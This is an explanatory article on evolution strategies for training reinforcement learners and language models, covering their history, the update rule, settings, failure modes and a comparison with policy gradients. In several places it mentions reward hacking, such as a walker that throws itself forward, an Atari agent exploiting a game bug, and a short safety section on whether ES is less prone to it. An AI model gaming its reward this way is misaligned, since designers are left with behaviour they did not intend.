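# Evolution strategies for training reinforcement learners: how they work, how they fail and what that means for safety

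## What evolution strategies are and where they came from

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of optimisation methods that improve a list of numbers by varying them at random and scoring the results. In machine learning the numbers are usually the weights of a neural network. The method adds noise to the weights to make many slightly different copies, scores each copy on the whole task, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well. Students in Berlin devised the earliest version in 1964 to shape objects in a wind tunnel. Researchers at OpenAI applied a simplified form to reinforcement learning in 2017, and since 2025 several groups have used it to train large language models.

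### Reinforcement learning with gradients

Reinforcement learning is training by reward instead of by worked examples. For example, a neural network can learn to make a simulated humanoid walk. At each step, the network receives the positions of the humanoid's joints and outputs the torques to apply to them. This function from observation to action is the policy, and the numbers that determine its behaviour are its parameters, or weights. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, trained a walking policy with about 167,000 parameters. An episode is one attempt, from the starting pose until the humanoid falls or time runs out. The reward is a number that the simulator returns at each step, mostly for moving forward. The goal of training is to increase the total reward over an episode, which writers on ES call the fitness.

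A gradient lists how fast the score would rise if each parameter increased a little. Backpropagation computes it by working backwards through the network, layer by layer, with the chain rule of calculus. This requires every step between the parameters and the score to have a derivative. The walker's score comes from a physics simulator in which feet strike the ground, and the trainer usually has no derivatives for that simulation, so the chain rule can't connect the score to the network's output.

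Policy gradient methods get around the gap by varying the actions. The network outputs probabilities over possible torques and the trainer samples from them, so episodes differ. When an episode goes well, backpropagation through the network (but not through the simulator) finds the small change in the weights that would make that episode's actions more likely. When an episode goes badly, the weights change in the opposite direction.

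The same scheme applies to a language model. The model is the policy, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, an answer is an episode, and the reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two policy gradient methods are the most widely used here. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the one that produced the data. It usually also trains a value model, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect, and reinforces actions that do better than predicted. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, making above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

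Trainers often want to know how far such a process has moved a model, which they usually measure with KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the original assign to the same text, averaged over what the trained model writes. A token with probability 0.8 under the trained model and 0.4 under the original contributes log 2, or about 0.69, and two models that agree everywhere have a divergence of zero. Many trainers subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point, partly to limit reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the stated reward in a way its designer did not intend. For example, if a walker is rewarded only for the distance it covers before falling, one that throws itself forward may score higher than one that takes careful steps.

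### What one round of ES does

ES adds noise to the parameters instead of the actions. In each round, the algorithm draws a set of random vectors, called perturbations, and adds each one to the current parameter vector to make one copy. The number of copies is the population size, N, and the standard deviation of the noise is the noise scale, σ. Each copy runs for a whole episode and receives a single fitness score. The algorithm then averages the perturbations, giving more weight to those that scored well, moves the current parameters a small step in the resulting direction, and discards the copies.

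OpenAI's blog post *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), which accompanied a paper of the same name, describes evolution strategies as "guess and check" on parameters, whereas policy gradients guess and check on actions. The function being optimised takes a million numbers, the policy's parameters, and returns one, the total reward. The algorithm uses no knowledge of how the function produces that number. This is black-box optimisation as Hansen (2016) defines it in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, where the only information available about the function is its values at the points tried.

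Whether that makes ES "gradient-free" depends on which gradient one means. ES never differentiates the network, and Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, accordingly class it as a zeroth-order method, one that uses values of the fitness but none of its derivatives. Yet the weighted average of the perturbations does estimate a gradient. It is the gradient of the smoothed objective, the average fitness of all the perturbed copies around a parameter vector:

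J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Here θ is the parameter vector, F the fitness, ε a vector of standard Gaussian noise, and E the average over that noise.

Averaging fitness over noisy copies of a policy can produce a slope where the fitness itself is flat. Suppose a policy has one parameter, and its fitness is 1 if the parameter exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. At 0, the derivative of the fitness is zero, so it gives no direction. With noise of σ = 1, about 16% of copies centred on 0 land above the threshold, compared with about 31% of copies centred on 0.5. The smoothed objective therefore rises between the two points. The copies that clear the threshold all have positive perturbations, so their average points towards higher fitness.

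For this reason, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, count ES among the gradient-based methods, along with policy gradients. Policy gradient methods differentiate the network, unlike ES, but neither method differentiates the simulator.

The smoothing also makes ES favour regions where a whole neighbourhood of parameters does well on average, to a degree that depends on the noise scale σ. Lehman and colleagues built a two-dimensional landscape shaped like a doughnut, with high fitness on the ring and zero in the hole. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, where the unperturbed parameters had the lowest fitness but their perturbed copies did best on average. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, much as ordinary gradient ascent did.

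### From a wind tunnel to language models

In June 1964, students in Berlin, including Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, were looking for a better shape for a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, recall that the students' method had two rules. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random. They kept the change if the result was no worse, and otherwise went back. This worked better than both adjusting one variable at a time and a gradient-following routine borrowed from numerical mathematics.

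Theory came later. In his 1965 diploma thesis, Schwefel found that a search with fixed, discrete steps can get stuck at a point whose nearest neighbours are all worse, which led to the use of continuous variables and Gaussian noise. In his 1971 dissertation, Rechenberg analysed two simple test functions and found that the step size is about right when roughly one trial in five is an improvement. He also found that progress per trial is inversely proportional to the number of variables, which was an early reason to doubt that such a search could train anything with millions of variables.

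In the mid-1970s, Schwefel began to produce a batch of offspring before selecting any, and in one variant he discarded the parents even if they were better than all their children. Many found this ridiculous. He used batches partly because a parallel computer could score all the offspring at once, though according to Beyer and Schwefel, almost no expert at the time expected commercial parallel computing before the end of the millennium.

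Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), whose standard form dates from 2001, also adapts the shape of the noise. It stretches the cloud of trial points to fit the contours of the objective, so the search can take long steps along a ridge and short ones across it. This requires a matrix with d(d+1)/2 separate entries for d parameters, which would be about 14 billion numbers for the 167,000-weight walker. CMA-ES has had its successes on much smaller problems.

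Beyer and Schwefel's tradition had developed through heuristics. In *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011), Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues continued work they had begun in 2008 and sought to derive a method from first principles. They replaced the population of survivors with a probability distribution, and selection with gradient ascent on that distribution's expected fitness. "Natural" refers to a correction that measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, regardless of which parameters describe it. Without the correction, updates become unstable as the distribution narrows.

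Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, simplified this for deep networks. They fixed the noise scale and made it equal in all directions, so that only the centre of the distribution moves. They also shared the random seeds among all the machines, so each machine could rebuild the others' perturbations and had to send only its fitness. This let them run 1,440 workers in parallel and rival standard methods on walking tasks and Atari games. In current machine learning, "ES" generally means this form, though Lehman and colleagues caution that it does not represent ES research as a whole.

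For some years, language models seemed too large for ES, since earlier implementations had handled a few million parameters at most. Some researchers searched only a small part of the model, such as the 325 parameters of a last layer. In 2023, the optimiser MeZO perturbed whole models, but along a single random direction per update. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues applied ES to every parameter of models with up to eight billion parameters. They used a population of only 30 and reported higher scores than PPO and GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. Sarkar and colleagues' version, EGGROLL, builds each matrix of noise from two much thinner ones, which speeds up training about a hundredfold for billion-parameter models with large populations.

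Work in 2026 has continued to address how much computation ES needs. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, halved the number of evaluations per perturbation direction and tested the result on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) splits the search into cooperating searches over subsets of the parameters, because standard ES still takes many GPU-hours.

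### Genetic algorithms, genetic programming and biology

People often quote a finding about one evolutionary method as if it held for another, and genetic algorithms, the nearest relative of ES, are the easiest to confuse with it. The version in Such and colleagues keeps a population of separate networks. In each generation the highest scorers become parents, every child is a copy of one parent plus Gaussian noise, and the best individual is carried over unchanged (elitism). Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which mixes the parameters of two or more parents. A genetic algorithm doesn't average perturbations, so it doesn't estimate a gradient. It discards a low-scoring child, whereas ES, once it has centred the scores on their mean, moves the parameters in the direction opposite to a low-scoring copy's perturbation.

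This affects the networks that training produces. Lehman and colleagues compared ES on the humanoid task with a genetic algorithm that used the same kind of mutation on the same network. At similar performance, the ES solutions withstood random changes to their weights much better. That is what one would expect if only ES optimises average performance over a neighbourhood of weights, so a robustness result for one method can't be assumed to hold for the other. Methods called evolution strategies can also differ in this way. The two-rule procedure of 1964 kept or rejected individuals, so in that respect it is closer to this genetic algorithm than to the ES of 2017.

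Genetic programming, associated with John Koza, evolves programs or symbolic expressions whose structure can change and grow, while ES as used today adjusts the numbers in a network whose layout is already fixed. An evolved program that exploited a bug therefore shows what selection on a flawed score can do, but not how often ES would do the same. Similar care is needed when drawing conclusions about ES from recent systems in which a language model proposes variations on prompts or code, because the model's own weights need not change.

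OpenAI's blog post concedes that ES has very little to do with biological evolution. An ES run centres on one parameter vector, and a designer decides what counts as fitness. The copies of that vector do not compete for food or reproduce, they are discarded after evaluation, and no lineages diverge. The effects of natural selection on animals may suggest hypotheses about ES, but these need to be tested on ES.

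### Three safety questions

After the plate, the Berlin group evolved a nozzle for a jet of hot water flashing into steam. The best shape was, in Beyer and Schwefel's words, "counterintuitively strange", and it took a while before anyone understood the supersonic two-phase flow that made it work. This early success already had the features that trouble people about training with evolution strategies. The nozzle did no harm, but three questions need an answer when the result is a trained agent or a language model.

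Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is less prone than policy gradients to reward hacking, in which training finds solutions that the designers did not anticipate and would not want. Their reason is that a distribution of solutions is harder to hack than a single one.

A model may lose earlier abilities while its fitness rises. This is called prior-task forgetting, and a fitness score that covers only the new task does not measure it. Abdi and colleagues reported forgetting under ES, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that their evidence comes from one model, one training task and one held-out benchmark.

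ES gives a whole episode one score, so training keeps no record of which actions earned it. The finished network still has the same layers and number of weights as one trained by backpropagation, and whether it is harder to inspect is an empirical question.

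## Running the algorithm: the update, its settings and how a run fails

ES increases the smoothed objective, J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)], without differentiating the fitness F. The update rule takes a few lines of calculus to derive and uses a noisy average. Most of the settings are meant to make that average more reliable.

### From the smoothed objective to the update

Write z = θ + σε for the parameters of one copy. The copies form a Gaussian cloud around θ, and p(z; θ) is the density of that cloud at z. The smoothed objective adds up the fitness at every point, weighted by the density there:

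J(θ) = ∫ F(z) p(z; θ) dz

Changing θ moves the cloud but leaves the fitness at any fixed point z as it was. The gradient of J therefore requires the derivative of p, which has a known formula, and not the derivative of F. For a Gaussian, the derivative of p with respect to θ is p(z; θ)(z − θ)/σ². Since z − θ = σε, this equals p(z; θ) ε/σ, and so

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The right-hand side is an average over random perturbations, so a sample can estimate it:

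g = (1/Nσ) Σ F_i ε_i

Here ε_i is the perturbation of copy i, a vector with one entry per parameter, and F_i is that copy's fitness, a single number. The sum Σ runs over all N copies, and dividing by N turns it into an average. Each copy lies only σε_i away from θ, so a small noise scale σ produces small differences in fitness, and dividing by σ scales them up to give a slope. Each entry of the result, g, estimates how fast the smoothed objective would rise if the corresponding parameter increased.

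Salimans and colleagues use this estimate in a short loop:

1. Choose starting parameters θ, a noise scale σ, a population size N and a learning rate α, which sets the length of each step.
2. Draw N perturbations, taking every entry from a standard normal distribution.
3. Run each copy, with parameters θ + σε_i, for a whole episode or on a whole batch of prompts, and record its fitness F_i.
4. Replace the scores with ranks or z-scores, if desired.
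5. Compute g = (1/Nσ) Σ F_i ε_i.
6. Set θ to θ + αg and discard the copies.
7. Go back to step 2, until the budget runs out or the fitness of θ stops rising.

Published learning rates follow two conventions, which differ in whether the factor 1/σ is written separately or absorbed into α. Qiu and colleagues absorb it, so their α of 0.0005 with σ = 0.001 corresponds to 0.0000005 in the formula above. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that the usual choice under their convention is α = σ/2 with 30 copies.

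### An example with two parameters

Suppose the fitness is F(x, y) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3 and doesn't depend on y. The run starts at (0, 0), where the true gradient is (6, 0), with σ = 0.1. It draws the perturbation (1, −2) and also uses its mirror image, (−1, 2).

The two copies lie at (0.1, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2), and they score −(2.9)² = −8.41 and −(3.1)² = −9.61. With N = 2, the factor 1/Nσ is 5, so the estimate is

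5 × [−8.41 × (1, −2) − 9.61 × (−1, 2)] = 5 × (1.2, −2.4) = (6, −12)

The x part equals the true gradient. The y part should be zero, but the better copy happened to have a negative y perturbation, and a single score doesn't separate the effects of the two parameters. With a learning rate of 0.05, the parameters move to (0.3, −0.6). The fitness improves from −9 to −7.29, but the change in y contributes nothing to the improvement.

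Averaging over many pairs removes this movement. For any perturbation (a, b) and its mirror image, the two scores differ by 1.2a, and the estimate is (6a², 6ab). The average of a² is 1, so the x part averages 6. (It was exactly right above only because a was 1. With a = 2, it would have been 24.) The average of ab is 0, because b is as likely to be positive as negative whatever a is, so the y part averages 0. Its standard deviation is 6 for one pair, 0.6 for the average of 100 pairs and 0.06 for 10,000.

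The x part averages exactly 6 because this fitness is quadratic. Kaya and Hashemi prove that on any quadratic, the difference between two mirrored scores gives the exact slope along the perturbation for any σ. For other fitness functions, the average is the gradient of the smoothed objective, which can differ from the gradient at θ.

### Population size

A larger population makes the estimate more accurate but requires more evaluations per update. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, when fitness is locally linear, an estimate averaged over M mirrored pairs has an expected squared error of (d + 1)/M times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of parameters. In the example, d is 2 and the squared length of the gradient is 36, so one pair has an expected squared error of 3 × 36 = 108. For the 167,000-weight walker, even 10,000 pairs leave an error about four times as long as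 the gradient.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) explains why 30 copies are enough to train a model with billions of parameters, even though this looks hopeless by this measure. It splits the update into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The expected length of the part along the gradient doesn't depend on the population size N, while the perpendicular part is noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This noise does harm only where the fitness curves downwards, and a language model's fitness hardly curves in most directions. Once N is large enough to make the harm small, adding copies makes the update more accurate but doesn't improve the reward.

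Dailey and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model from Alibaba, while training it on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. From saved checkpoints, they drew 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes and measured how much each one raised the reward. The gain grew with N and levelled off at around N = 30, even though by their formula an update at that population size still moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

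Smaller models may need more copies. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, runs with 16 copies came within 0.01 of runs with 64 after 300 updates for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but a model of half a billion needed 32 to come that close. Researchers who trained game players and walkers from random weights used far more. For example, in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) drew 5,000 perturbations per update for Atari games and 10,000 for a walking humanoid. Training from random weights may not always need so many, since Dailey's group trained a small image classifier that way with only 16. Language models can also use large populations, because with the low-rank perturbations of Sarkar and colleagues each copy takes little compute to run.

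### Noise scale

The noise scale σ sets how far the perturbed copies are from the current parameters θ. If σ is too small, the copies behave almost alike, and the differences between their scores are mostly accidental. This happens even when nothing in the evaluation is random. Dailey and colleagues moved the Sudoku model along a random line in parameter space, always selecting its most probable token, and found that its accuracy jittered over distances much shorter than the usual perturbation. If σ is too large, the copies land where the fitness no longer follows its slope at θ, and their scores no longer show which direction from θ improves it.

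Their analysis gives a best value between the two:

σ* = (2s² / tr(Q²))^(1/4)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in the score, Q is the matrix of curvatures, and tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures. The best σ is larger when scores are noisier and smaller when the curvature is sharper. Because of the fourth root, the dependence is weak, and s has to quadruple before the best σ doubles. Trainers don't know s or Q in advance, so in practice they try a few values of σ.

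Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the mean reward by 70 to 100% in Kaya and Hashemi's experiments on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The right value depends on the network. Conti and colleagues used 0.02 for their humanoid, twenty times the usual figure for language models. Each weight in a language model therefore changes less, but a large model's copies can still be further from their parent overall, because a perturbation's length is about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. That length is about 8 for the humanoid's 167,000 weights and 84 for seven billion weights at σ = 0.001.

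Older forms of ES adjust σ during the run, but Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from this.

### When every copy is worse than its parent

ES can improve even at a value of σ where no copy beats the current parameters. In Dailey and colleagues' runs on Sudoku and the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, all 30 copies scored below their parent for long stretches of training, yet the parent kept improving. This contradicts Salimans and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that it was crucial for some perturbations to lead to a better return, because ES could not improve otherwise.

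The two-parameter example shows how this happens if we add 10,000 parameters that are already at their best values, each of which lowers the score by the square of its displacement. With σ = 0.1, every copy loses about 100 points through these parameters, give or take 1.4. A perturbation of +1 in x adds only about 0.6. Every copy therefore scores far below the parent, but copies with positive x perturbations still do better on average than copies with negative ones. The large loss is nearly the same for every copy, because random vectors with this many components have nearly equal lengths, so it cancels when the copies are compared. The update then takes a much shorter step than the perturbations did. The gain from a step is proportional to its length and the loss to the square of its length, so a short enough step raises the fitness.

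In the Sudoku runs, smaller noise (σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.00025) produced a larger share of copies that beat the parent than σ = 0.001 did, but the model learned much less. Dailey and colleagues also tried updating the model with only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average.

The copies' scores are therefore a poor guide to progress. The parent needs its own evaluation, which takes one extra run per round. The share of winning copies can fall to zero without indicating failure, as long as the parent's score is still rising.

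### Mirrored pairs

Mirrored sampling evaluates every perturbation in both directions, as in the example. Without it, the single copy at (0.1, −0.2) would have given the estimate (−84.1, 168.2), which has the wrong sign for x. The error comes from the constant part of the score. All scores near the origin are close to −9, and this −9 multiplies the perturbation whatever its direction. Its effect averages out slowly over many copies, but cancels immediately in a mirrored pair, along with the loss from curvature and anything else the two copies share, such as a batch of unusually hard prompts.

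Mirroring takes two evaluations per direction. Subtracting an average score also removes the constant, and it needs only one. Kaya and Hashemi subtract from each copy's score the mean of all the other copies' scores, so every evaluation can explore a new direction. For the same number of evaluations, this halved the squared error of the estimate, but the more accurate updates hardly improved the trained models. With evaluations and updates both held equal, 13 of 14 comparisons showed no clear difference in results. When they used the saved evaluations to make more updates in the same time, results improved significantly in 11 of the 14. This fits the plateau that Dailey and colleagues found, where beyond a certain accuracy, making more updates helps more than making each one more accurate.

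*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* likewise found no advantage for mirrored pairs on grade-school maths problems, and Qiu and colleagues don't use them. The case for mirroring is strongest when the scores are not otherwise transformed.

### Ranks and z-scores

With raw scores, one lucky copy can determine an entire update. Suppose most copies of a walker score about 100 and one scores 6,000. The sum Σ F_i ε_i then points almost exactly along that one perturbation. Such extreme values can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable, according to *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012). Ranking the copies prevents this because each copy's weight then depends only on its place in the order. The 6,000 gets the same weight as any other top score would. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact weights matter little as long as they rise with rank.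 Salimans and colleagues adopted ranking partly because it made ES less likely to fall into local optima early in training.

Ranking also means that changing the scores doesn't affect the update as long as their order stays the same. Designers therefore don't need to tune the size of the reward, but they also can't strengthen a penalty that already puts a copy last. If subtracting a thousand points for a rare accident ranks the copy that has it last, subtracting a million has no further effect.

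Z-scores keep the relative gaps between the copies' scores. A copy's z-score is its score minus the population's mean, divided by the population's standard deviation. Qiu and colleagues use z-scores to keep the scale of rewards consistent across tasks and during training. In a direct comparison, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that z-scores gave consistently higher training rewards than unnormalised scores.

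The drawback is that z-scoring fixes the length of the update. Dailey and colleagues show that this length is about α√(d/N) under Qiu's convention, whatever the scores were. Updates based on raw scores shrink as the copies' scores get closer together, but z-scored updates keep moving the model just as far at each step, even when there is little left to learn, unless the trainer lowers α or stops the run.

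### Weight decay and shared seeds

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. In ES, it keeps the weights from growing so large that noise with a fixed σ has little effect on the network's behaviour and the copies become hard to tell apart. Salimans and colleagues used it for this reason when training from random weights. Qiu and colleagues, who start from a finished language model, omit both weight decay and Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step according to its past gradients.

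With shared random seeds, workers need to send each other only their fitness scores, and the mathematics stays the same. A seed is a short number from which a random number generator always produces the same sequence. Salimans and colleagues saved further time by having every worker fill a large block of memory with Gaussian noise once at the start, then read perturbations from random positions in it. Training the humanoid took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

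Workers that finish early have to wait for the longest episode, so the same group capped episode length, for example at twice the average. This keeps the processors busy at least half the time, but a policy gets no credit for anything that happens after the cap.

For language models, seeds mainly save memory. At two bytes per number, one perturbation of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and 30 would take 420 gigabytes. Qiu and colleagues store only the seeds. They add the noise to the model one layer at a time, score the model, then regenerate the same noise and subtract it. Each process needs only enough memory for the model and one layer of noise.

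### Averaging only the best copies

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested whether the simpler update used in the ES of the 1970s would do as well on Atari games. Its canonical ES runs 798 copies and keeps the best 50. The rest have no influence on the update, whereas bad copies do influence it in the version of Salimans and colleagues. The new parameters are a weighted average of the 50, with about 8% of the weight on the best copy and 0.02% on the fiftieth. The update doesn't use a separate learning rate, mirrored pairs, weight decay or Adam.

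Chrabaszcz's group ran both algorithms three times on each of eight games. For each game, they compared the two algorithms' best runs, then their second-best, then their worst, which gave 24 comparisons. After the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors, canonical ES was significantly better in nine, significantly worse in seven and not significantly different in eight. Each test compared 30 episodes from one trained network with 30 from another, so a significant result shows that the two networks differ, not that one algorithm is generally better. Still, the overall result shows that the 2017 refinements are not essential for games of this kind.

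The group tried keeping from 10 to 400 copies. The best number differed from game to game, and they settled on 50 for every game. They had also planned to adapt σ, as canonical ES normally does. With 1.7 million parameters and at most a few thousand updates, σ barely changed, so they removed the adaptation.

### Copies that act alike

ES learns only from differences in reward between copies. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly perturbed networks tended to repeat one action, whatever was on the screen. Such copies rarely earn any reward, so ES has few differences to learn from. Counting how often each copy takes each action makes this fault easy to spot.

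Their remedy was virtual batch normalisation. Before training starts, an agent plays at random to collect a set of reference screens (128 in Conti and colleagues' experiments). Each layer of the network then rescales its signals using the mean and spread of the signals that the reference screens produce there. Small differences between screens now have a larger effect on the output, so even a network with random weights takes a variety of actions. In the simulated hopping and swimming tasks, where actions are continuous, small changes to the weights changed the movements too little. Salimans and colleagues therefore divided each action's range into ten steps, which made the copies' behaviour more varied.

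### Copies that score alike

Copies can also behave differently but receive the same score. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player must complete a long sequence of moves before earning any points, ES scored zero in experiments by Salimans and colleagues and by Conti and colleagues. With mirrored pairs or centred scores, equal scores produce no update, and the fitness curve stays flat. Raw scores that are equal but not zero are worse, because each update then moves the parameters in a random direction.

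Right-or-wrong rewards make ties common in language models too. If a batch holds 16 questions, a copy can only score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 16. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, estimate the probability q that the two copies in a mirrored pair tie:

q ≈ 1 / √(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

B is the number of questions in the batch, p is the model's accuracy before training, and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' answers, which is high when they get the same questions right. Ties become rarer as the batch grows and more common as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 47% accuracy and 16 questions per batch, the formula predicts ties in 18.6% of pairs, and Cho and Han measured 19%. Across 12 combinations of model and batch size, the formula's average error was 0.02.

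If q is the chance that one pair ties, the chance that every pair in a population ties is q raised to the number of pairs. To have a 95% chance of at least one usable pair, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two pairs. The worst case measured, a seven-billion-parameter model with only four questions per batch, needed five. A trainer can estimate q before training by scoring a couple of hundred mirrored pairs and counting the ties. If too many pairs tie, larger batches or a score that gives partial credit will help.

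A run can fail even with a usable signal. When Cho and Han used two pairs and z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six of their test settings (three sizes of Qwen model on two tasks). The z-scores were the cause, because with only two values they are always +1 and −1, so a gap of one question leads to as large an update as a gap of ten. When Cho and Han switched to raw scores and changed nothing else, none of the six runs collapsed and five improved. In the sixth, the smallest model held steady on maths problems that were probably too hard for it. Z-scores therefore suit populations of about 30 but are risky with only a few pairs.

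### Local optima and the search for novelty

A run can also stall at a mediocre policy that beats everything near it. In the game Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that in most runs the agent dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. Surfacing takes time the agent could have spent scoring, so a copy that rises only partway scores less than one that stays down. The fitness curve then shows a long plateau well above the score of random play. The curve can't show whether the plateau is the best the network can do, so someone has to watch the episodes.

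Conti and colleagues addressed the problem by rewarding copies for behaving in new ways. The designer first chooses how to describe behaviour. They used the humanoid's position at the end of the episode and, for Atari games, the contents of the console's memory at each step. An archive stores the behaviour of earlier policies, and a copy's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and the ten most similar behaviours in the archive. The update rule stays the same except that novelty replaces fitness. The algorithm also maintains three to five parameter vectors and updates those with the most novel behaviour most often.

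Three versions of evolution strategies that can seek novelty have been tested. One ignores the reward and seeks only novelty, and another gives equal weight to the ranks for reward and novelty. The adaptive version begins with reward alone. It shifts 5% of the weight to novelty whenever 50 rounds pass without a new best score, and shifts weight back to reward when the score improves.

For the main test, Conti and colleagues placed a three-sided enclosure in front of the humanoid and rewarded it for distance travelled forwards. In all ten runs, the humanoid trained with ordinary ES walked into the enclosure and stayed there. The table gives the median scores they reported, over ten runs for the humanoid and five for each game.

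| Task | ES | Novelty only | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Humanoid without trap | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960.0 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885.0 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The version with equal weights beat ES in all five games where ES had stalled early. In the other games, such as Zaxxon, searching for novelty mostly wasted effort. The adaptive version avoided much of this waste and beat ES in eight of the twelve games. It failed on Seaquest because it shifted its weights too slowly. When it adjusted them every 10 rounds instead of every 50, it matched the version with equal weights.

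The experiment gives limited evidence about novelty itself, because the novelty versions used several parameter vectors while ordinary ES used one, and Conti and colleagues did not separate the effect of novelty from that of the extra vectors. The description of behaviour also helped the search considerably. A humanoid can only finish in new places by learning to walk, which is why novelty alone produced a competent walker. For a task without such an obvious description, defining useful novelty may be as hard as repairing the reward.

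### Differences between runs

Runs that differ only in their random seed can finish with very different scores. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran canonical ES on Pong three times and got average scores of 21, 11.2 and −9.8, on a scale from −21 to 21. Their three runs of the OpenAI version on Beam Rider finished at 4,617, 1,306 and 714. On Qbert, one of the three canonical runs scored over 260,000 by exploiting a bug that the other two did not find.

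A single trained network's score can vary just as much from one episode to the next. The best Breakout network averaged 105.7 points over 30 episodes with a standard deviation of 158, although the episodes differed only in a few random moves at the start. Running more episodes gives a better estimate of a network's average score, but measuring how reliable the method is requires more training runs.

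Three runs are too few to show how often training fails. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a close relative of ES that needs little enough computation to repeat many times, and tests it with 100 random seeds on each of six simulated movement tasks. Training succeeded for a large fraction of the seeds, but not all.

Runs that start from the same language model may vary less in reward. At each of two noise scales, Qiu and colleagues trained a model four times to give concise answers. The mean rewards were 0.889 and 0.919, with standard deviations across runs of 0.004 and 0.008. The KL divergence from the original model varied much more, with means of 0.274 and 0.813 and standard deviations of 0.096 and 0.212. Runs that earned nearly the same reward had therefore changed the model's behaviour by noticeably different amounts.

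## Deciding between evolution strategies and gradient-based reinforcement learning

Policy gradient methods add randomness to the actions, so their gradient estimates get noisier as episodes get longer. ES adds randomness to the parameters instead, so its estimates get noisier as the number of parameters grows. The choice depends largely on which effect is larger for the task, though the resources needed to run an episode and the available hardware can matter more.

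### Noise in the actions and noise in the parameters

Suppose an episode has T steps and earns a total reward R. From that one episode, each method can estimate a gradient:

Policy gradient: R × [∇ log p(a₁) + ∇ log p(a₂) + … + ∇ log p(a_T)]

ES: R × ε/σ

In the first line, p(a_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log p(a_t) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The second line is one copy's contribution to the ES estimate g. Both lines multiply the reward by a record of the random choices that led to it. A policy gradient method makes a new random choice at every step, so its record is a sum of T terms, whereas ES makes its random choices before the episode starts, so its record doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

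Salimans and colleagues use this to compare the variances of the two estimates. If no single action affects the total reward much, the variance of each estimate is roughly the variance of R times the variance of the record. The variance of R is similar for both methods if they explore about as much as each other. The T terms in the policy gradient's record are uncorrelated, so their variances add and the sum grows nearly in proportion to T, while the variance of the ES record doesn't depend on T.

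For example, suppose a policy with one parameter, θ, pushes a cart at every step with force θ plus noise of standard deviation 1. Here ∇ log p(a_t) is the noise at step t. The sum of these terms has a variance of 10 after 10 steps and 1,000 after 1,000 steps, so if R varies equally in both cases, you need 100 times as many episodes to get an equally accurate estimate for the longer task. ES with σ = 1 uses a single random number with a variance of 1 in place of this sum, for both tasks.

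When a long episode goes well, the plain policy gradient reinforces all 1,000 random deviations in it, although perhaps only a few helped. The effects of the others average out slowly over many episodes.

### What discounting and value functions change

Trainers rarely use policy gradients in this plain form. They often add discounting, which gives an action less credit for later rewards. A reward k steps after the action is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, the effective length of an episode is about 1/(1 − γ) = 200 steps, however long it really lasts.

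Discounting future rewards works well if actions have short-lived effects, as in many Atari games, but it biases the gradient estimate if the effects last longer. If a walker twists its leg at step 100 and falls because of it at step 900, the fall can count for less than 2% of its full weight when the trainer assigns credit to the twist.

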